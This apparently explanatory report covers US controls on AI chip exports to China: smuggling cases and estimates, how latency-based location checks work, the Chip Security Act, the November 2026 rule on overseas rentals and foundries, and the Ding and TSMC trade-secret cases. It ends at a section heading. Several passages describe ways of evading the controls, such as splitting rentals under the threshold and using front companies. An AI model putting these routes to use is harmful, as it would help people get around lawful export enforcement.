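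The method predates both cases. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in a complaint that in 2023 three people ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of Thai companies, intending them for China. Of these, 600 contained a controlled chip. At least one large case has led to a conviction. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas disclosed that Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

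### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine court records, press investigations and Chinese market prices with guesses about what these sources miss. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

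Epoch AI's newer estimate puts all smuggling through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so one B200 counts as more than two H100 equivalents. The two estimates are therefore not directly comparable, and the larger number alone is not enough to conclude that smuggling has grown.

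The court cases offer a rough check on these ranges. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. AI servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, though newer models with B200s can cost around $450,000. If Company-1's purchases were all eight-chip servers:

$2.5 billion / $281,000 × 8 ≈ 71,000 chips

$2.5 billion / $450,000 × 8 ≈ 44,000 chips

By the same method, the $510 million of servers in April and May 2025 would have held about 9,000 to 14,500 chips. The Malaysian payments to Earthmade would have bought about 5,000 chips in 2024.

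If the allegations are true, the bottom of CNAS's range now looks too low. Earthmade alone would account for half of the 10,000 chips, and Company-1 was already buying in 2024. The cases are less useful for estimating the top of the range, because prosecutors find only some smugglers and nobody knows what share. The total could be close to what investigators have already found if a few very large schemes make up most of the trade, or several times higher if there are many more resellers like Earthmade.

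CNAS's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 probably exceeds the number of licensed H200s that had reached mainland China by early November 2026. Smuggled chips are harder to use well than licensed ones because buyers get no official support, may not find enough identical servers for a large training cluster, and have to find spare parts on the grey market.

### Who enforces the controls

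BIS investigates these cases with the FBI and other agencies. It employed fewer than 600 people in 2025, including those who process licences and write rules. CNAS found that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for the year that ended in September 2026. The administration had asked for about $303 million. Company-1's alleged purchases alone were worth more than ten times the budget Congress approved.

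More inspectors would help, but every visit requires the host country's consent and usually gives the owner some time to prepare. The December 2025 inspection suggests how smugglers could use that time. Officials also have to choose which sites to visit, because BIS makes somewhat more than a thousand checks a year across all controlled products.

Some of the enforcement falls to the countries that the servers pass through. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, and Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips that July. Both governments have their own reason to act, because they want foreign companies to keep building data centres in their countries.

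Smugglers also now stand to earn much more per server than when the alleged Super Micro scheme was running. The mainland price of an eight-H200 server has tripled in a year to over $800,000, almost three times what Lui allegedly paid for each server.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American agents had also hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves. Trackers can help build a case against a known suspect, but they are less useful for finding an unknown one, because agents must choose which boxes to track before the boxes leave.

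In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a programme that would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines, as a cheaper source of leads. The programme fits the Super Micro case well, because warehouse workers, auditors and shipping clerks might all have known something was wrong. A reward might also have tempted Company-1's employees, whom American investigators could not otherwise reach.

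### How a location check works

Location verification would measure where a chip is instead of relying on an inspector to check a label. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described a system that uses a trusted server at a known location and a secret key inside each chip.

The server sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge. The chip signs it, using its key to compute an answer that no other chip could give. The server checks the answer against a record made at the factory and measures how long the answer took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

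No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. It also rules out the rest of mainland China, since even the southern tip of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

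The owner of a chip can delay its reply, but that only makes the chip appear farther away. Routing the reply through a nearby computer cannot make a distant chip look close, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than light travels through fibre. A cautious checker would use that speed instead, and the same 8-millisecond reply would mean the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore, which still rules out all of mainland China.

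Real networks are much slower than these limits because cables do not run in straight lines and every switch adds a delay. A chip 400 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to respond, which proves only that it is within 1,000 kilometres. The servers therefore have to be fairly near the data centres they check, and checking the same chip from several servers can narrow down its location.

### What the check needs and what it misses

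The secret key must stay inside the chip, and the software that uses it must resist tampering, because anyone who copied the key could have another device respond from Singapore while the real chip ran in Shanghai. The trusted servers also need protection. Nvidia's recent AI chips already carry such keys, which customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine before they give it confidential data. Regulators would therefore be extending an existing feature, but they would need to test how well it withstands attacks by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

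The check also needs a network connection. Some lawful operators, such as banks and defence contractors, keep their most sensitive machines offline and would need another arrangement, perhaps a trusted server within the building. Chips in storage cannot respond either. A missing response is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove smuggling.

If one million chips had to respond every day and one in a thousand failed to do so because of maintenance or a bad connection, the system would raise 1,000 alerts a day. BIS could not investigate them all, but it could ignore short gaps and look for whole groups of servers that had not responded for weeks.

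Checking a chip's location by its response time is also harder near borders. The Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres from Hanoi, so a trusted server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. Few ordinary connections are reliably that fast. The method is much better suited to Singapore and Malaysia, which many of the alleged smuggling routes passed through.

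A chip's location also does not identify its user. A server in Malaysia would pass every location check while a company in Beijing used it over the internet. Regulators have to address remote access through licence conditions and customer checks, and BIS made new rules for Southeast Asia in November 2026.

Company-1's replicas would have failed the checks immediately because they had no working chips to sign anything. Regular checks from the first delivery might also have exposed the scheme by the middle of 2025, before the August audit. The checks could not have recovered servers already in China, but Super Micro could have stopped filling new orders. Prosecutors say more than $500 million of servers moved within about three weeks.

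### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill in March 2026, the same month as the first Super Micro charges.

The bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips, and products that contain them, before they leave the United States. It would let companies use software, hardware or both. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a product was somewhere other than its authorised location, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering.

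The Commerce and Defense departments would then study stronger protections and could later require them. This second stage matters in the dispute over security because those protections could do more than report a chip's location.

Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, argued that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Supporters see verification as a way to sell more chips to countries such as Malaysia, because the government could allow larger exports if it could confirm where the chips were.

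New hardware takes years to design, so to meet the 180-day deadline, the first version of chip tracking would have to rely on features that chips already have. It would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have taken to China, because their new owners have no reason to install an update that reveals where the chips are.

### The dispute over backdoors

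China reacted to the proposals before any of them became law. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a system. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that location tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk and submit documents.

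Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons, and the H20 predates any American requirement for tracking. China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the chip, since it wanted companies to buy from Huawei. Still, the concern was not absurd, because a government that already controls who may buy a chip might well want to control what happens to it later, and members of Congress were openly discussing how to do so.

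In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, used a similar argument against Washington, writing that building kill switches or backdoors into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few companies adopted it.

The comparison is persuasive for a kill switch and for a system that lets officials read a customer's data. A secret shared across millions of devices is unlikely to stay secret forever, and an attacker who learned how to use the switch could shut down hospitals, banks and research centres that run on the same chips.

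A simple location check, in which the chip signs a random number and returns it, gives the server no power over the chip or access to the user's work. Reber's post was mainly about kill switches and backdoors, while the bill's first stage requires only location verification.

The location check still adds software that attackers can probe, and spies would target a list of where the world's AI chips are. Both risks are smaller than those of a kill switch, and engineers can reduce them by publishing the software for inspection and recording only a country or region. The second stage of the bill is harder to defend because nobody yet knows which features it would require.

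Trust may be a bigger obstacle to chip tracking than engineering is. Foreign buyers cannot easily confirm that a chip does nothing more than its maker claims, and some may choose Chinese chips because they distrust the American government. For now they have few good alternatives, given Nvidia's share of the market and Huawei's limited output. That could change if Chinese plants learn to make more advanced chips.

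Nvidia has since built its own, milder form of chip tracking. In December 2025 it described optional software that monitors the condition and temperature of customers' chips and can estimate their location from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The software was to be available first for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia said the software could only read information and could not shut a chip down.

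Smugglers will not install a voluntary system. The system would be more useful if BIS or Nvidia required it for large sales, so that a buyer who switched it off would lose future deliveries. This rule would work without a kill switch, and it would affect buyers like Company-1, whose business depended on Super Micro continuing to fill its orders.

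## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them legally in Malaysia or Japan, where the chips would pass any location check. Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required a licence for larger rentals.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when someone ships an item or releases controlled software or technology. Renting a data centre's chips involves neither, because the chips stay where they are while the tenant sends in data and gets back results, such as a trained model. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power this way, and it repeated the point in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

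Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad for ordinary commercial use, with some limits. In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies that wanted to own the chips, even through a subsidiary abroad, also had to buy from licensed sellers, although Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute over whether that had always been clear.

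### How much Chinese companies rented

BIS did not estimate the total when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best evidence comes from press investigations of individual deals.

In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. That November, it reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent had access to much of a cluster of 15,000 B200 chips in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection. In March 2026, the *Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

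The last three deals involve about 53,300 chips. Treating them all as B200s and converting them by TPP gives:

53,300 × (36,000 / 15,832) ≈ 121,000 H200s

By early November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 licensed H200s each. Renting therefore probably gave them more computing power than licensed imports, though ByteDance's deal was still a plan when the *Journal* described it and Tencent may not have used all the chips in Osaka. Renting also let them use Blackwell chips, which the January 2026 rule excluded from easier licensing, and avoid China's own import limits.

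### The control on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the chips themselves rather than treating their rental as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking who will use the computing power.

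The control also applies to chips already abroad. The regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can require a licence, as a shipment can. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, however small their share of the server's value.

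"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of the chips added together:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The limit is low compared with the large deals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the limit, and the 15,000 in Osaka would be 45 times the limit. But 758 H200s are still useful. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s, took about two months to train V3. A tenant just below the limit could do the same amount of computing in about five months.

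The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system, so a rental split between buildings may still fall under it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos on TikTok, and a data-centre owner may not be able to tell whether ByteDance also uses the same chips to train a language model.

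BIS will review applications for the data-centre licence case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to Chinese companies' own sites abroad. Tencent would therefore still have a better chance of renting B200s in Malaysia than of buying them.

### The five added countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

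The country licence requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says this exception depends on monthly reports. The exception covers only the country requirement, so Amazon could bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence but would need a data centre licence if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

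### When each part takes effect

News reports disagreed about the dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) said the 90 days applied to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The rule itself gives 90 days only to data centres that were already serving Chinese or other restricted customers above the limit.

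| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments and new large rentals | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Tighter checks on chip foundries | 19 November 2026 |
| Grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days |
| Deadline for public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres with existing customers to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

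A data centre that misses the February deadline but keeps its customers will "face future export restrictions", which in practice could mean losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so owners can't be sure that a new licence will settle whether those rentals were legal.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

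Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia. It orders 1,000 B200s and plans to rent 400 of them to a Chinese company that trains language models. The rental comes to 14.4 million TPP (400 × 36,000), which is over the limit.

| Transaction | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier ships 1,000 B200s to the data centre | No licence | Licence, because of the country and the planned tenant |
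| The Chinese company rents 400 B200s already there | No licence | Licence |
| The Chinese company rents 300 B200s already there | No licence | No licence, at 10.8 million TPP |
| The Chinese company buys 400 B200s for the site | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused |

The "before" column covers the case where nobody knew of a military or weapons use. If the data centre's owner were American, the supplier would not need a country licence but would still need a licence because of the tenant. If the Chinese company had been renting the 400 chips since the summer, the owner would have until 17 February to get a licence.

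### Why the rule also covers foundries

A Chinese company can also get computing power by designing its own AI chip and having a foreign foundry make it. Huawei has not been able to do this openly since 2020, when the United States barred foundries that use American technology from supplying it without a licence. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside.

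TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 by administrative decision, without a court verdict.

The scale was much larger than in a typical smuggling case. The two million dies estimated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies would be enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C processors. These would match the total processing performance (TPP) of about 790,000 H200s, if Huawei could package all the dies and get enough memory for them.

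BIS responded in the same month with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. A foundry must now work through these checks:

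1. If the chip is a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, the foundry presumes that it needs a licence.
2. If BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the presumption no longer applies.
3. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, certain other restricted countries or any of the five added countries, approval is the only way to lift the presumption. Without it, the foundry needs a licence.
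4. For designers elsewhere, the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a phone processor may have about 20 billion. The count covers the whole package because a designer could otherwise stay under the limit by ordering several small dies and joining them later. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff.

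*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains the change as a way to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could also lose some lawful business, since small designers had relied on the transistor count to avoid applying for approval. A Singaporean start-up making a modest camera chip would now need approval or a licence.

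The 2025 presumption would probably have exposed an order like Sophgo's, because TSMC would have had to count the transistors or ask for a licence. The new check on the parent company is meant to catch customers that disguise themselves better. It still depends on the foundry finding the real owner, and a front company with a European address and a hidden Chinese investor could pass the third check.

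### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for the United States' closest partners and for small orders. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most countries, including the five in the new rule, could have imported at most about 790 million TPP under ordinary licences through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators would have had separate allowances.

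The Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power a country could hold, even if no Chinese company used it. Its conditions also restricted remote access. Hogan Lovells notes that some buyers in allied countries had to promise not to pass on the chips' benefits elsewhere, including by renting them out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), but days before the deadline BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally withdraws most of it, including the control on model weights.

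The new approach causes less trouble for countries such as India and Poland, which no longer face a cap. But controlling tenants requires more information than enforcing a national cap, which officials could check largely from shipping records, because they must find out who uses each data centre.

Congress has been working on a different legal route, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to cloud computing itself. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that the extension matters most for data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies to chips that go abroad, so it appears to leave a Chinese company free to rent B200s in Virginia. The bill would let BIS require a licence for such rentals too,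 and would give BIS a firmer legal basis if a data-centre owner argued in court that a rental was not a transfer. It would not by itself set a threshold or ban any rental. A related dispute over whether using an AI model remotely counts as an export arose with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Whether the rule will work

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way of closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Some data-centre owners in Southeast Asia built sites for a few large Chinese tenants and may lose those tenants under the rule.

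Supporters can reply that AI chips are scarce, so other customers will want the capacity. This is more convincing for Nvidia than for a data-centre owner in Malaysia, because Nvidia can ship a chip to another country but the owner can't move a building or its power supply. The exception for American companies also gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors, which may make governments in the region less willing to help enforce the rule.

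A larger problem is identifying who is renting the computing power. Tang and Tran report that groups linked to China have already rented it through intermediaries to conceal their identities, and warn that customers can split their work into many small rentals. A company that rented 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 3,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them.

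Splitting is much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, since each group of chips can run its own copy of the model. The rule may therefore slow training more than it affects China's shortage of chips for serving users. BIS could lower the threshold, but providers would then have to collect more information about researchers and small companies with no ties to China.

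Rentals make enforcement easier in one way. Cloud companies already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a server that has reached Shanghai is hard to recover. Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on overseas data centres "quite doable", because BIS can attach conditions to the original export.

BIS will still need people to check those conditions, and it has few in the region. The rule requires exporters, data centres and foundries to investigate their own customers. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. That prospect could persuade a government to act, but it won't help BIS identify a false tenant. The alleged schemes involving Super Micro and Megaspeed suggest that some buyers will go to great lengths to hide the real customer.

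It is also unclear how strictly BIS will judge applications. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. BIS will still handle the licences, and under a case-by-case policy it could refuse or approve most of them without changing the rule.

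Another objection is that tighter controls will push Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. Tang and Tran expect some customers to look for non-American cloud companies, but this would not help much if those companies also used Nvidia chips, because the rule applies to the chips regardless of who rents them out. Moving to Huawei would avoid the rule, but Huawei cannot yet make enough processors to replace large overseas rentals, so the stronger short-term pressure is towards smuggling. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in the same week that the rule took effect, which left Chinese companies with two fewer lawful ways to get advanced computing power.

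China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's pause on its broadest rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, more than a month before existing data centres need their licences. Beijing could therefore ask Washington to soften the rule in return for another extension of the pause.

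## Stolen chip designs, trade secrets and model weights

Controls on chips and rented computing power do little to protect knowledge, which an engineer can take out of a company on a laptop or in their head. The best-documented American case involving AI secrets is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026 a jury found that Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen trade secrets to benefit China's government. In August a judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the ones that involved China.

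### What Ding copied

Google's data centres use graphics processors (GPUs) that it buys and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that it designs itself. Ding joined the company in 2019 to work on the software that runs these data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of secrets. Three cover TPUs, from the chips' internal specifications to the software that links thousands of them. Two cover the machines and software that Google built around its GPUs, and two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data between servers.

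Some of the material concerned future products. The U.S. Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) alleged that material on versions 4 and 6 of the TPU was stolen between June 2022 and April 2023. Google did not announce its sixth-generation TPU until May 2024.

The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, apparently counting only the documents that prosecutors presented as trade secrets.

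A Chinese company would have struggled to use the chip designs directly, because it would still have needed an advanced foundry and high-bandwidth memory. Software for coordinating thousands of chips is easier to reuse, since it helps a company get more out of whatever chips it has. Zhisuan, the start-up Ding founded in China, planned to sell such software. In November 2023, Ding circulated a company document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", which referred to Google's computing platform.

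### How Google missed the copying

According to prosecutors, Ding pasted the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored and logged some transfers out of its network, but a new PDF probably looked less suspicious than a copy of a confidential file. The uploads ran from May 2022 to May 2023. During that time, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and he began to set up Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

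Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at his American office while he was abroad.

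Google took 19 months from the first upload to find the copying, although its own records showed the transfers. By then Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

American law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. For theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese start-up is not the Chinese government. The maximum sentence per count is 10 years for theft and 15 for espionage.

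Ding's lawyers disputed the theft itself, arguing that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They portrayed him as an engineer who, like many in Silicon Valley, planned a start-up while still employed, and who kept notes to remember his work, according to The Wire China. In closing arguments, they told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

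Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all seven counts of theft and all seven of espionage. To show a link to the Chinese state, prosecutors had relied on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled bodies.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At a hearing in June, Chhabria had said the timing was a problem because Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from that September and October. Ding did have such plans when he downloaded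 the files to his own computer in December 2023, but the judge said prosecutors had never argued to the jury that this download was itself a theft.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports put the fine at either $2,500 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) or $25,000 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

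Ding's sentence is light compared with those in similar cases. Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's self-driving car secrets with no foreign state involved, got 18 months (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Chenguang Gong, who took missile-sensor technology, got 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Both had pleaded guilty, which usually shortens a sentence. Chhabria's low opinion of Ding's skill may have helped Ding. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

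On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities connected to MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up programme that had funded it (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The department had first used the act that February, against a Russian broker (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). Beijing strongly objected to the October sanctions (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The sanctions are not evidence that Zhisuan or its investors served the Chinese state, because officials did not have to convince a jury of that.

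Cases can also end without a conviction when the recipient is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

### TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

Taiwanese courts imposed much longer sentences in a case that did not involve China. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From August 2023, he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so he could photograph the screens. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login and sent Chen Li-ming more photographs. The files included details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and Chen Li-ming wanted to help his new employer win equipment orders from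 TSMC, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

In April 2026, Taiwan's intellectual property court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six in a case over leaked TSMC trade secrets. Two other TSMC engineers received three and two years. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

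CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on the National Security Act. That law punishes passing core technology to a hostile power, and also taking it for use outside Taiwan, whoever receives it. Taiwanese prosecutors therefore had to show that the 2-nanometre process was a protected technology, whereas American prosecutors had to show whom Ding meant to help. The Taiwanese test is easier to meet and probably deters more people. It can also apply a national security law to what is mainly a commercial dispute between a chipmaker and its supplier.

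In a newer Taiwanese case, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents, after an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military (James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

### Hiring the people who know

A company that hires engineers with the right knowledge may not need stolen files. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build China's prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. Signing bonuses ranged from 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. This secrecy suggests the organisers expected trouble, but it does not prove that any engineer took documents or broke a confidentiality agreement.

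The law usually lets engineers use their general skill and experience in a new job, but it forbids using a former employer's secrets. The boundary between the two is hard to draw. An engineer who remembers that an approach failed can save a new employer a year of experiments without copying anything, and the old employer may never find out. Employers can try to prevent this with contracts that ban work for a competitor, but California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce them.

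Even a successful lawsuit may only delay the transfer of expertise. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, later worked for Samsung, until Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang in 2015 from working there through the end of that year. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, which has since learned to make 7-nanometre chips. Liang cannot account for all of that progress, but few stolen documents could have helped SMIC as much as an experienced manager who knew what to try next.

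Governments have tried to restrict hiring itself. The United States controls expert help for Chinese chip plants, and Taiwan requires Chinese companies to get permission before they recruit there. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said they were examining 11 companies, including SMIC, for alleged violations. Such rules work best when a known company recruits openly, and are much weaker against a retired engineer who moves to China or a front company that conceals who is paying.

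### Why stolen weights are different

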